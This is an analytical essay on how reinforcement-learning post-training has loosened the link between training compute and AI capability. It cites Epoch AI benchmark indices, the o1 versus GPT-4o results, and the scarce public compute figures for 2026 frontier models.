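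Reinforcement learning weakens the link between total compute and capability most when it starts as a small share of total compute. Suppose a model uses 100 units of compute in pre-training and 1 unit in reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or 9%. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If the same is true of a tenfold increase, the model improves at least as much as if its total compute had risen to about 1,000 units through more pre-training.

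OpenAI's o1 may have far outscored GPT-4o with little extra training compute. Epoch AI believes, but is not certain, that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. Denain estimated that the score rises about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 10% more pre-training compute would have added about half a point, and a gain of 29 points would have taken about 260 times the compute. Some of the gain comes from o1 reasoning for longer before it answers.

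Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect of this change in four measures of progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of growth curve to earlier models and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures (the general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines described progress best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

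The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on those conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a change. Since the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, the acceleration may be smaller in fields where success is harder to verify.

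The four measures track progress over time, not against compute. Faster progress could mean that developers were using much more compute for reinforcement learning, that each unit of compute was producing more improvement, or both. At about the same time, reasoning models also began to use more compute while answering, and the report doesn't separate these changes.

A rough comparison suggests that growth in total training compute explains only a minority of the progress. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Yet o3 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4 on the index. Across all models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scores rise by 12 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, tripling the compute would add only six or seven points. The largest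 training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but they didn't produce the best models.

This break may be temporary. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, tripling the compute for reinforcement learning doubles the total, so total training compute would reflect much more of the change. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that reinforcement learning compute couldn't keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year, so GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra's lead on the index is compatible with that forecast, but testing the forecast would require a reliable compute figure for Astra.

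### Compute figures for 2026 models

Little seems to be public about the training compute of closed models released in 2026. For example, Epoch AI's table of recent models gives no training compute figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May. This is only one model, but the missing figure continues a pattern that was already clear for the leading models of 2024 and 2025.

Outsiders can calculate pre-training compute for some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's V4 series and Reflection AI's Beam. However, the best open-weight models have scored an average of 8 points below the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The most reliable compute figures therefore come from models below the frontier, and a trend fitted to them must be extrapolated to the models that matter most for compute thresholds.

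Even a published figure for pre-training compute can be a poor guide to how well the finished model performs. In Epoch AI's index table, the July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash scores 154.4 and the April preview of V4 Pro scores 149.2, with intervals that don't overlap. V4 Pro took 3.9 times as much pre-training compute, which would put it five or six points ahead at the average gain within families. If DeepSeek kept the original pre-training for the July version of V4 Flash, three months of further post-training outweighed that difference in compute. Without a compute figure for the further post-training, nobody can tell how much of the reversal came from additional compute and how much from better methods.
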